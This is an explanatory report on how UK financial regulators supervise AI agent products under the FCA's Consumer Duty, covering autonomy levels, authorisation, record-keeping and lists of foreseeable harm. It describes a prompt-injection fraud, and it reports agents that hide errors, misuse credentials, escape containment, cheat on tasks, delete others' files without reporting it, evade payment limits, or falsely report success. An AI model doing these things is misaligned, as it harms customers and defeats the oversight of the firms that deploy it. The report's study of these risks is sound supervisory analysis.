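# How regulators supervise AI agent products under outcome duties instead of prescribed controls

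## What an outcome duty requires and why AI agents test it

Financial regulators protect customers partly through prescribed controls, which are specific safeguards that firms must install. They also impose outcome duties, which legally require firms to achieve or avoid a stated result but let them choose how. For example, a prescribed control might require a payment app to refuse any transfer above £500 until the customer confirms it. An inspector could check this by trying to send £501. A rule that the same app must not cause its users foreseeable harm is an outcome duty. The firm might meet it with a £500 limit, a lower limit for new payees, a delay, a phone call to the customer or a new method, so an inspector can't check compliance with a single test.

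The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, relies on an outcome duty for its retail rules. Firms are starting to offer customers AI systems that act for them as well as answer their questions. The example agent, a hypothetical product, moves savings and pays bills for 100,000 customers. It takes 20 actions a month for each customer, or 2 million in total. No UK rule lists the safeguards such a product must have, so a supervisor has to start from the duty.

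### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty came into force on 31 July 2023. The FCA sets it out in *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, a chapter of its Handbook, which marks binding rules with R and guidance with G. The duty's overarching requirement is Principle 12, under which a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Three cross-cutting rules "exhaust" what Principle 12 requires, so a supervisor who alleges a breach of the principle must point to one of the three.

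One rule requires firms to act in good faith, which the Handbook describes as honesty, fair and open dealing, and conduct in line with what customers reasonably expect. An example of bad faith in the guidance that fits automated products closely is doing the same task faster when it benefits the firm than when it benefits the customer, without objective justification. If the example agent moved money into the firm's own savings account within seconds but took two days to send it to a rival's, the firm would need an objective justification for the delay.

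Another rule is to avoid causing foreseeable harm, which is roughly harm that a prudent firm in the same position could reasonably have expected. A firm can break this rule by act or omission, and through its role in a distribution chain even where another firm contributes to the harm. The guidance covers design, terms, marketing, sale and support. A firm with a continuing relationship with the customer must keep avoiding foreseeable harm for the whole life of the product. The rule does not require firms to prevent all harm. Some products carry inherent risks, as a mortgage carries the risk of repossession, and a firm does not breach the rule if it reasonably believes that the customer understood and accepted them. Firms that sell agents may well argue that the occasional wrong payment is such a risk, but whether they could reasonably believe that customers understood and accepted it depends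 partly on how well they designed and explained the product.

The remaining rule requires firms to enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. A firm that gives advice or manages money at its discretion may rely on the objectives a customer has disclosed, unless it should know that they are plainly out of date. This exception matters for an agent when the firm can see that a customer's circumstances have changed. For example, a customer might set the agent's mandate, the set of actions it may take and their limits, in January, and the firm could see from her account that her wages stopped arriving in May.

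Below the cross-cutting rules come four sets of rules on outcomes. All four impose real obligations, and all four leave the hardest choices open.

| Outcome | What the rules require | What the example agent's firm must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Define a target market, test the product, and approve it and any significant adaptation before marketing | Which tasks to test, how often, and what result is good enough |
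| Price and value | Charge an amount that is reasonable relative to the benefits, and review that assessment regularly | How to value the time or interest a customer gains, and the personal data she gives up |
| Consumer understanding | Communicate in a way that customers are likely to understand and can act on in good time | How to explain a mandate covering actions that nobody has listed in advance |
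| Consumer support | Include "appropriate friction", and put no unreasonable barriers in the way of complaining, switching or cancelling | Where the agent should stop and ask |

These outcome rules define only part of what the cross-cutting rules require, so a firm could satisfy every row of the table and still cause foreseeable harm that the table doesn't cover. Firms that make investment or insurance products mostly follow separate product-governance rules instead of those in the first row.

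The Duty concerns results, but it also prescribes a good deal of process. A firm must run an approval procedure, carry out a value assessment, and give its board a report on customer outcomes to review at least once a year. It must not launch a new product if testing shows that the product does not meet the needs of its target market. The rules are less specific about the content of these steps. A manufacturer must test "appropriately", always qualitatively and also quantitatively where the product and its risks call for it, but the rules set no pass mark. A firm would therefore breach the Duty by skipping testing, even if no customer lost money, but might not breach it if it tested well and a customer was still harmed.

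The standard for all of this is what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm doing the same work with the same kind of product. Higher risk and greater complexity call for more care. Under the guidance, a prudent firm picks a reasonable solution and also considers which customers that solution fails, and why.

### What makes a product an agent product

In an agent product, an AI system plans and takes actions for a customer or firm, beyond giving information. A chatbot can tell a customer that another account pays more interest, and she may or may not then open it. An agent product would open the account and move the money.

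The FCA Board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) attributed the difference between a language model and an agent to what firms connect to the model. A language model on its own produces text, but once a firm gives it tools, a place in a workflow and permissions, it can update a customer record or initiate a payment. Mills also warned that vendors use the word "agentic" loosely, sometimes for old rules-based workflows with little autonomy. A standing order that pays the rent each month acts for the customer without making any decisions, whereas a genuine agent chooses how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person.

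How much they choose varies. Mills set out five levels, named after the role left to the human:

- **Operator (level 1):** the person uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise a product's terms.
- **Collaborator (level 2):** the person and the AI work through a comparison of savings accounts together.
- **Consultant (level 3):** the AI recommends a switching plan and the person decides.
- **Approver (level 4):** the AI prepares a transfer and the person authorises it.
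- **Observer (level 5):** the AI acts within limits the person set beforehand, and the person looks at the results.

The example agent operates at level 5 when it pays a bill without asking, and at level 4 when the firm requires it to get approval, such as for a new payee. Because one product can operate at both levels on the same day, its label matters less to a supervisor than three facts Mills singled out: what the system may do, how much it decides for itself, and where it needs human approval.

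### Where agents strain supervision

Speed and scale come first because they turn small error rates into large numbers of people harmed. Suppose the example agent has a harm rate, the share of its actions that cause harm of a defined kind, of one in 10,000. A clerk with the same rate who handled 500 payments a month would make a harmful mistake about once every twenty months, which most managers would consider a good record. The agent would make 200 a month. Its mistakes may also resemble one another, because one flaw can affect every customer in similar circumstances. The people affected are also unlikely to be watching, since they delegated the task so that they wouldn't have to. Mills noted that where AI makes thousands of small decisions over time, harm may occur before consumers are aware of it, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that little harm has occurred.

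Agents also change after launch. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models, the most capable kind, between late 2025 and July 2026. A supplier may update the model behind a firm's product while the product's screens and terms stay the same. Even an unchanged model can get worse at its job as products, fraud patterns and customer behaviour change, which engineers call model drift. Some newer systems also keep learning from fresh data while in use. Mills concluded that assurance for higher-risk uses cannot be a one-off exercise. The Handbook already requires manufacturers to approve "significant adaptations" before marketing them. The firm itself first judges whether a new model version counts as one, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it does not.

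The same agent may also behave differently from one run to the next. Language models can give different answers to similar questions, particularly when the wording, context or settings vary. Mills thought this was tolerable in drafting but much harder to justify where customers need consistent treatment. If two customers have the same balance and the same bills, and the agent pays one's rent on Friday but holds the other's until Monday, the firm may have to show why. Running the case again won't always explain the difference, because the agent may act differently the second time. One successful trial of a task also doesn't prove that the agent can be trusted with it, because the agent may succeed only some of the time.

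Supervisors have seen versions of these problems before. Call centres handle huge volumes, software changes after release, and human advisers are inconsistent. An AI agent combines all three problems in a product that can move a customer's money without anyone checking.

### The FCA's position and the Mills Review

The FCA has said it does not plan "to introduce extra regulations for AI". It relies on existing frameworks, mainly the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their areas of a firm. It argues that flexible rules suit a fast-moving technology better than detailed ones, and that this approach will also help UK growth.

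Mills largely agreed. In July 2026, after 140 written submissions and a long round of meetings, he found that the regulatory framework "remains sound" and called for "progressive adaptation, not wholesale replacement". Respondents wanted to know how to apply the existing system and had not asked for a different one.

In Mills's level-by-level assessment, the Consumer Duty works well at levels 1 to 3, where a person still takes the decision. At level 4, it becomes harder for a firm to show that customers understood and consented to what happened. He marks level 5 as a pressure point because continuous decision-making may make outcomes difficult to evidence, and one-off consent may not be enough for an agent that goes on acting for months. He rates the Senior Managers Regime much the same way. The framework therefore works best where AI does least, so his overall verdict gives limited reassurance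 about a product like the example agent. Mills writes in his foreword that he was proud to help build the Consumer Duty. He may be inclined to favour it, but his support also makes his account of the strain at level 5 more persuasive.

The FCA published Mills's seven recommendations for its Board and Executive to consider, so they are not yet policy. They range from a review of the regulatory perimeter (the legal boundary around activities that need FCA authorisation) to new AI tools for the regulator's supervisors. The third recommendation, which bears most directly on evidence, is that firms should be able to demonstrate how they deliver outcomes. They would do this by monitoring the system's behaviour, continuing to test it after deployment, using controls that detect when it leaves its expected bounds, and having governance that responds to what they find. This is a useful list of the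 kinds of evidence a firm should hold, but it sets no thresholds, so a firm with a weak version of each item could still claim to have them all.

Lawyers advising clients on the Mills Review expected clarification but no new duties. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime would stay unchanged, clarification on autonomous AI would follow, and a publication on good and poor practice would come out later in 2026. The FCA then made a statement on agents in November 2026.

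### How far UK firms have gone

The best figures on actual use come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, against 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators cautioned that the samples are not directly comparable. Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions on agents.

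Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. The 80% may overstate the use of agent products, because the same share reported agents that provide decision support, most of which would not meet the definition above. Some 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Most deployments served staff, and productivity and coding tools were the most common. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

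Supervisors therefore have some time but few examples. Under the prudent-firm standard, they can compare a firm with others carrying on the same activity, but on these numbers perhaps nine firms in the sample will let agents do any one of those sensitive jobs by late 2027. There is no settled practice yet for judging whether a firm's testing is too thin or its monitoring too slow.

The survey results also suggest what a supervisor would find when asking firms for evidence. Of the firms that completed the survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, adds that only 24% of firms claimed a deep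 understanding of these third-party systems, and that 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. These figures are self-reported, so the true picture is unlikely to be better.

A supervisor who visits the example agent's firm might collect an AI policy, an approval file, a supplier's assurance, test results and a log that grows by 2 million actions a month. If a rule prescribed a control, she would check that the firm had it and that it worked. Under the Consumer Duty, no rule specifies a control, so she has to decide which of these records, or what missing evidence, would show compliance.

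## Finding who owes the duty and who holds the evidence

A supervisor can demand records only from companies she has legal power over, and the Consumer Duty binds only firms that the FCA regulates. Before judging an agent's tests or monitoring, she has to find out which company owes the duty and which has the records. For an ordinary savings account, the bank owes the duty and has the records. But an agent may involve a bank, a model supplier and an app company, and the FCA may regulate only the bank.

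### Which agents need authorisation

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it an offence to carry on a regulated activity as a business in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. Separate regulations do the same for payment services. The main guidance on how this applies to agents is the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), issued on 24 November for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA listed payment services, financial promotions, credit broking, financial advice and some information services as activities that may need authorisation. The FCA was most concerned about agents that start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions at speed and scale.

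The FCA also said that a business which calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation, and noted that Parliament sets the regulatory perimeter. Scottish Legal News reported in *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* that Mills recommended in July that the FCA consider, within three to six months, whether the perimeter should cover general-purpose models. The FCA can't extend the perimeter itself, so this would need legislation.

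A product can also become regulated after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes an app that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that bring it inside the perimeter. Suppose a technology company launches an app in January that explains how savings accounts work, which is probably unregulated. In March the app starts showing customers their current-account balances from several banks, which may be an account information service. In May it passes loan applications to lenders, which may be credit broking, and in July it pays bills, which may be a payment service. The company might need authorisation from March, even though it never relaunched the product.

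The point at which a product starts giving financial advice is harder to date. The FCA acknowledged that perimeter questions can be complex where language models rely on personalised context. A general answer about pensions may become a recommendation once the model has stored that the user is 61 and has £40,000 in cash, even if no engineer has added a feature. A supervisor therefore needs a dated list of the product's functions and a sample of real conversations, as well as the company's own description. The FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and to back them with operational safeguards. A disclaimer alone is weak evidence that an app doesn't give advice, since the app can still recommend a fund beneath it.

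The Consumer Duty applies to regulated firms, so a company that needs authorisation but lacks it does not owe the duty. It is in breach because it operates without authorisation. The FCA said it has powers to intervene in such cases and will use them if necessary.

### Who has the records

Suppose an agent pays a customer's £900 rent to a fraudster after reading an email with a planted instruction to use new bank details, an attack known as prompt injection. To judge whether a firm should have prevented this, the supervisor needs to know what the customer had authorised, what the agent read, which version of the model was running, and whether anyone had tested it against such emails. Where the supervisor can find this information depends on who supplied the agent.

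| Arrangement | Who owes the Consumer Duty | Who holds the logs and test results | What the FCA can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's own agent, on a model the bank built | The bank | The bank | The bank's records |
| A bank's agent, on an outside model | The bank, and usually not the model's supplier | The bank has the mandate, the agent's actions and its own tests; the supplier has its model tests and change history | The bank's records directly, and the supplier's mostly through the bank's contract |
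| A general-purpose assistant that the customer brings | The bank for its own service, and the assistant's supplier only if the FCA regulates it | The bank has the payment instruction; the supplier has the customer's request, what the assistant read and how it was tested | The bank's records, and the supplier's if the FCA regulates it or investigates it for unauthorised business |

When a bank runs its own agent, it cannot shift responsibility to another firm. The FCA can require a regulated firm to produce information and documents, and can order a report from an independent expert, called a skilled person, usually at the firm's expense. These powers reach only records that exist, so if the bank logged the £900 payment but not the email, no legal power will recover the agent's reason for paying. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) described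 British banks as ahead of European rivals in trialling agents for customer-facing tasks, and reported that NatWest was testing the technology for investigating complaints.

Few banks build a leading model themselves, so their agents will probably run on outside models more often than on their own, but the bank's duty is the same. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported the regulator's reminder that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. According to Albu, this holds whether the firm builds the system or buys it. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

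The evidence, however, is now split between the bank and the supplier. The bank can record what it sent to the model, what came back and what the agent then did. The supplier knows how it trained the model, what attacks it tested and what it changed last month. UK outsourcing rules partly address this by requiring a bank that outsources a critical or important function to secure access to the relevant data and premises for itself, its auditors and its regulators. A supervisor should check whether the bank treated the model as outsourcing of this kind, because a standard model-access contract may not include that right. In the joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, about four in five firms relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about third-party systems, which suggests that many would do badly on this check.

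A supplier may have good reasons to refuse some requests for evidence. Training methods are trade secrets, and detailed records of successful attacks could help attackers. A small firm also has little bargaining power with a large AI laboratory. But some of the missing evidence matters more than the rest. A supplier's general tests show little about whether the example agent pays the right landlord, and the bank can test that itself without seeing inside the model. The bank can't easily work out which version of the model ran on a given day, or when the supplier changed it. It may still have a good case without the training records, but without version records it can't show that its customers used the model it tested.

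### Reasonable steps when the supplier changes the model

Under the Senior Managers Regime, the FCA can act against an executive personally if the firm broke a requirement, the executive was responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, and she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it. The FCA has to prove all three, including the lack of reasonable steps. Its guidance rules out judging with hindsight, so a harmful payment does not by itself show that the executive failed to take reasonable steps.

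Suppose the supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will replace the model behind the example agent. One executive finds out which tasks depend on the model, has her team re-test them, keeps the old version until the results arrive, and records why she approved the change. Another forwards the notice to the technology department and hears nothing more. If the new version pays some bills twice, the bank may have breached the Consumer Duty under either executive, but the FCA would have a much stronger case against the second.

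When a supplier changes the agent without notice, most of the reasonable steps come earlier, when the bank chooses the supplier and signs the contract. The executive could have insisted on fixed versions and advance warning, or arranged for staff to make the agent ask for approval if its behaviour shifted. If no supplier would agree to such terms, she could have given the agent a narrower mandate. She will struggle to argue that nobody told her about a change if she accepted a contract with no notice clause.

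The supervisor also has to find the responsible executive. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, but an agent that pays bills could fall under the head of retail banking, technology or operations. If none of their statements covers decisions about model changes, the bank has a weakness even before anything goes wrong. The regime did not originally extend to firms that hold only a payments or e-money authorisation. Those firms owe the Consumer Duty, but when one of them provides the agent, the supervisor should check whether any senior manager is answerable under the regime.

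### What the Critical Third Parties regime adds

The Critical Third Parties regime gives the regulators direct power over some suppliers. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers) and the FCA can then demand information from the supplier and require it to report incidents and test its resilience. Charltons Quantum reported that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told firms to strengthen their governance of third parties and prepare for greater scrutiny under the regime.

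This gives a conduct supervisor only limited help, because the powers apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated, and they concern resilience. The regime would fit well if a model went down and several banks' agents missed bill payments on the same morning, but badly if the model stayed up and got slightly worse at spotting forged emails. The rules cover how a designated supplier manages changes to its services, so the regulators might obtain an update history that no single bank could get, though the bank's own responsibility would stay the same.

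### Assistants that customers bring

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on the day the FCA issued its guidance. Muse can send emails, book travel and make purchases, and had passed 10 million downloads since its US debut in September (Faisal, 2026, *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*). The US version can read bank statements and see balances, investments and mortgage details. The UK version launched without these functions, and Meta said it would connect Muse to UK banking services only after engaging with regulators and obtaining any licences it needed. Meta also says that Muse must ask the user before every purchase, including at shops she has already linked and where her card details are on file (GeekRadar, 2026, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*).

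According to Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, the FCA asked to test Muse jointly with Meta before the launch, and Meta declined (Stenlund, 2026, *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*). If circumstances suggest that a company is doing regulated business without authorisation, the FCA can appoint investigators who can demand documents and answers. Without grounds for suspicion, it mostly has to ask a company outside its regulatory perimeter for evidence, and the company can refuse.

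The bank still has duties when a customer's assistant contacts it. According to Albu, the FCA wants firms to plan how they will recognise an agent, check the customer's consent and the limits of the agent's authority, and help the customer when a transaction goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on. Refusing all of these payments would be the simplest control, but it could shut out customers who find ordinary banking apps hard to use, including some with disabilities. Accepting them all would leave the bank relying on permissions it has not seen. In the rent example, the bank's log might contain only a valid instruction to pay £900, while the forged email would be in the assistant supplier's records.

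Banks object to carrying the cost of this. David Postings, chief executive of the trade body UK Finance, asked in a speech why banks should bear full responsibility when a fraud starts on a technology platform and its AI helps the transaction along. He wanted regulators and the government to settle who is responsible before business models become entrenched. FintecDaily's *Meta(META.US)个人AI助理Muse登陆英国惹恼金融业* (2026), which reported the speech, noted that regulators had not clearly said technology companies would be liable. It also quoted Natalie Lewis, a partner at the law firm Travers Smith, who sees the main obstacle as payment rules written on the assumption that a human authorises each payment. A year earlier, UK Finance (2025) had warned against adding regulation and guidance on agents prematurely. The two positions are compatible, but both would suit its members. Postings is still right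 to question this arrangement, because the assistant's supplier has less reason to keep detailed logs or share them if the bank always pays for the fraud.

### What the regulators do jointly

Other regulators have power over suppliers that the FCA can't easily reach. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings the FCA together with the data protection regulator (ICO), the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. According to dig.watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the DRCF's March 2026 paper on agentic AI described a "many hands problem", in which it is hard to tell who is liable because a model provider, a system provider and the company that deploys the agent each contribute to a harm. The paper divided oversight among them. The model provider monitors the model and keeps emergency controls, the system provider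 adapts these tools to the setting, and the deployer watches the agent in operation. The regulators would not accept "my agent did it" as a defence. The paper was meant to contribute to debate and isn't regulatory policy, so a supervisor can use this division of roles to decide whom to question but can't enforce it.

The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators would work together as use grows. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of firms bringing these products to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quoted the DRCF's complaint in the letter that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

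Muse is an early example of what this cooperation can produce. The CMA (2026) talked with Meta for several weeks before the launch, after which Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA holds suppliers responsible for understanding their agents' risks and for telling customers what different levels of access and autonomy could lead to. It is still reviewing how Muse works in practice, and the DRCF regulators have opened a shared form for reporting problems with any agent. Meta also agreed to a voluntary reporting scheme with the ICO, whose chief executive said it would let his office "scrutinise" the technology, as Faisal reported.

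The CMA and the ICO offer an FCA supervisor useful but indirect routes to evidence. Both can legally require a supplier outside the financial perimeter to provide information, but they would do so to enforce consumer or data protection law, and the law limits what regulators may share with one another. The ICO might learn, for example, that an assistant had read a customer's email without proper permission, but it would have less reason to ask how often the assistant pays the wrong person.

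## Deciding which harms are foreseeable

Once a supervisor knows which firm owes the duty, she has to decide which harms it should have avoided. An agent that pays bills can go wrong in many ways, and the firm doesn't have to prevent all of them, so she needs a list of the harms a prudent firm would have expected. If a harm is missing from the firm's own list, the firm has probably not designed against it, tested for it or monitored for it.

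### The legal test

The FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations* states that "A firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers", but doesn't define "foreseeable". The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* treats harm as foreseeable if a prudent firm, acting reasonably, could have predicted that its action or omission would lead to that harm. This guidance isn't binding, but it sets out the regulator's view of how firms might comply.

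The test for foreseeable harm is objective. It covers what the firm knew at the time and what it could reasonably be expected to have known, so a firm can't shorten its list of harms by failing to look. Under the guidance, a small firm isn't expected to collect as much information as a large one, but every firm is expected to collect enough to avoid foreseeable harm. A firm that uses an agent will find it harder to claim ignorance. The example agent has to read each customer's balance, bills and income, so if a customer's pay arrives on a different date each month, that information is in the firm's systems even if no employee has noticed it. The guidance doesn't settle whether a firm "knows" what only its software has processed, but a firm that built the software to use this information could reasonably be expected to know it.

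"Causing" covers omissions and harm to which others contribute. The FCA's examples of foreseeable harm include customers who fall victim to scams because a firm's systems for detecting or preventing them were inadequate. A firm with inadequate systems can therefore cause foreseeable harm when a fraudster tricks its agent into sending him a customer's rent, even though the fraudster is the main cause of her loss. The firm only has to act on what it can control, which includes whether its agent acts on new bank details in an email but not whether someone hacks the landlord's email account.

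The FCA's *PRIN 2A.7 General* defines the prudent firm as one that carries on the same activity with the same product and takes appropriate account of its customers' needs. The example agent should therefore be compared with another bill-paying agent rather than a bank that offers standing orders. What customers reasonably expect also matters, and a firm's marketing influences this. Customers can reasonably expect more from a firm that advertises they will never have to think about a bill again than from one that sells a basic reminder service. Few bill-paying agents exist yet, and even when they become common, usual practice will be evidence of the standard but won't define it, because a whole industry can be careless.

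The FCA updated both chapters on 26 June 2026 without changing the test. The foreseeable-harm rule keeps its July 2023 wording. The prudent-firm rule now refers to "the Consumer Duty", a term that the FCA's *Targeted Clarifications of Handbook Materials Instrument 2026* (2026) had defined the day before. More changes may follow from the FCA's *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation that closed in September. It covers the Duty's scope and how far firms in a distribution chain can rely on each other. According to the law firm Linklaters, it also includes a draft revision of FG22/5. Baker McKenzie (2026) expected any final rules in the first quarter of 2027. A supervisor should check which version was in force when the firm made the decision she is examining.

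### Acting before and after harm appears

The cross-cutting rules require firms to act proactively and reactively. Before launch, a manufacturer must use its approval process to assess all relevant risks to the target market, including risks to vulnerable customers, and to ensure that the design avoids foreseeable harm. A firm that launched the example agent without a written list of harms would struggle to show that it had done this.

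A firm has to keep adding to its list of foreseeable harms after launch. Suppose a shop's loyalty scheme starts sending emails that look like invoices, and the firm's agent pays four of them in June. Perhaps no prudent firm would have expected this in May. By July the firm has four complaints, and the harm is foreseeable for all 100,000 of its customers. Because the firm has a continuing relationship with them, it must now act. A firm that sold a product once and had no further involvement would not have to act on a harm that became foreseeable later.

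The firm must also put right any foreseeable harm it has already caused, with compensation where appropriate. The FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) lists questions a firm should ask, including what caused the problem, how long it has lasted, how many other customers it may have affected, and whether it affected vulnerable customers differently. In one of the FCA's examples of good practice, a firm had a forum of specialists who checked whether a problem found in one part of the business also existed in others. The example agent's firm could similarly search its log for every payment to the loyalty scheme, including those nobody complained about.

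The list of foreseeable harms should also include those caused by switching the agent off, because under the guidance a firm can cause foreseeable harm by withdrawing a product abruptly. If the firm responded to the loyalty-scheme problem by shutting the agent down overnight, customers who relied on it to pay their bills might miss their rent.

### Harms a firm need not prevent

Section 1 introduced the exception for inherent risks that customers understand and accept. The FCA's examples are risks that remain even when the firm does its job well, such as a fall in the value of an investment. An agent that pays the wrong person has done its job badly, so a firm that calls wrong payments an inherent risk of agents is applying the exception too broadly, even if its terms mention such payments.

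The guidance also allows for cases where a firm learns of a problem too late to act. If a customer loses her job the day after the agent moves £400 into a savings account with a notice period, the firm could not have known in time. A firm also doesn't have to interfere in a transaction where a prudent firm would not. For example, a bank doesn't have to warn a customer who pays by debit card that her credit card may offer more protection. By the same reasoning, an agent doesn't have to ask before paying each routine bill.

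A firm may also let a customer insist on a choice it thinks will harm her, as long as it takes steps to ensure that she understands the risks. This exception fits agents poorly, because an agent may make a transfer in May under a mandate the customer set in January, without her ever seeing it. She has not insisted on that transfer, as she would have by confirming it after reading a warning that it would leave her with £20.

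### Building the list

A useful list starts from what the agent can do. An insurer in the FCA's examples of good practice identified where customers were most likely to come to harm, such as during sales or claims, and directed its next compliance audit there. The same approach works for an agent, at the level of single actions:

1. Write down every action the agent's permissions allow, whether or not the firm intends it. Include inaction, since the rule covers omissions.
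2. For each action, ask how it could go wrong.
3. Ask which customers it would hurt most.
4. Estimate how badly it would hurt them, counting the consequences as well as the money.
5. Find out whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly.

Most firms will find step 2 the hardest. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as prompt injection; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. A firm can check its list against these three categories. If every entry involves a misunderstood request, the firm has probably overlooked attackers.

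For a product that handles money, at least four kinds of failure need attention. The agent may misread an instruction. It may exceed its mandate, sometimes while keeping to the literal wording. A third party may manipulate it. The agent may also pursue a proxy, a measurable goal that usually matches the customer's interest, and continue when the two diverge. Step 3 covers customer vulnerability, because an error that annoys one customer can leave another without food or heating.

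### The example agent's list

Suppose the example agent can read customers' bills and emails. Its mandate is to earn as much interest as it can without making any single payment over £1,000. Working through the steps might identify these five harms, worst first.

| Harm | Kind of failure | Severity | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays £900 rent to a fraudster after reading a forged email | Manipulation by a third party | High: the customer falls into arrears and may not have another £900 | The payment, rarely; the firm can refund her if it finds out soon enough |
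| On a Friday it moves £150 into savings, and a customer with irregular pay can't top up her energy meter | A routine transfer that harms a vulnerable customer | High: she spends the weekend without heating | The transfer, within minutes; the weekend, never |
| It locks £3,000 away for a year to earn £9 more interest, and then her boiler breaks | Pursuit of a proxy | Medium: she has to borrow to repair it | Only if the savings provider allows early withdrawal |
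| It splits a £1,400 garage bill into two payments of £700 to stay under the limit | Action beyond the mandate | Medium: she loses the chance to dispute the bill before paying | Only if the garage agrees |
| She writes "pay the nursery half now" and it pays the full £800 | Misread instruction | Low: she may be overdrawn for a few days | Usually, through a refund or credit |

The energy-meter case involves the smallest sum but ranks second. It's the easiest to miss, because the agent's log would show a successful transfer within the mandate. A firm that measured severity in pounds, or counted only failed payments, would leave it out.

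The firm has to ask which customers a design fails. Suppose the transfer rule in the same case works for 97,000 customers with regular salaries but fails 3,000 whose pay varies. Under PRIN 2A.7, a prudent firm would ask why it fails the 3,000 and what else might help them. FG22/5 goes further and gives the use of algorithms, including AI, in ways that could harm consumers as an example of bad faith. This includes cases where bias leaves some groups with systematically worse outcomes that the firm can't justify objectively.

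A firm needs data to identify vulnerable customers before it can protect them. The Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, described firms as facing a difficult balance between the FCA, which expects them to collect enough information, and the ICO, which expects them to collect little. The example agent can see irregular pay in the account it already reads, so the firm could leave more money in such accounts without asking customers about their health or family.

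The ranking leaves out likelihood because the firm can only guess at it before testing. A low rank is no reason to ignore a harm, since even rare mistakes add up over 2 million actions a month. Another firm might reasonably put the garage bill above the locked savings. A supervisor should ask why the firm chose its order and look for missing harms, but she shouldn't insist on her own order.

### What published failures add

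A firm can reasonably be expected to know more as others publish their failures. FG22/5 lists press reports, complaints and letters from the FCA among the ways firms learn about sources of harm. The Handbook also requires manufacturers, in their regular reviews, to take account of any event that could materially affect the risk to their customers, and this requirement is not limited to events inside the firm.

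Firms that offer agents can now read many public accounts of AI misbehaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had misbehaved, including by hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Free public registers also list such cases. An entry in the OECD's register, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), describes agents that escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised access at other companies.

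The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for which Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for the best model to 62.8% for the worst. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

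These cases should add harms to the example agent's list. The five harms in the table don't include a false report, in which the agent fails to pay the rent but tells the customer it has paid. A firm that had read about models hiding errors would add this and rank it high, since the customer might learn the truth only from her landlord. The deleted file also has an equivalent in banking. An agent told to find £500 for a bill might empty a joint savings account where the customer's partner was saving for a tax payment.

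In late November, the FCA also warned that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and it outlined good and poor practice (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). The Handbook guidance names FCA communications as a source of information on emerging trends, so a UK firm could hardly argue after that date that it had not thought about an agent exceeding its mandate.

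### Whether a known kind of failure makes each instance foreseeable

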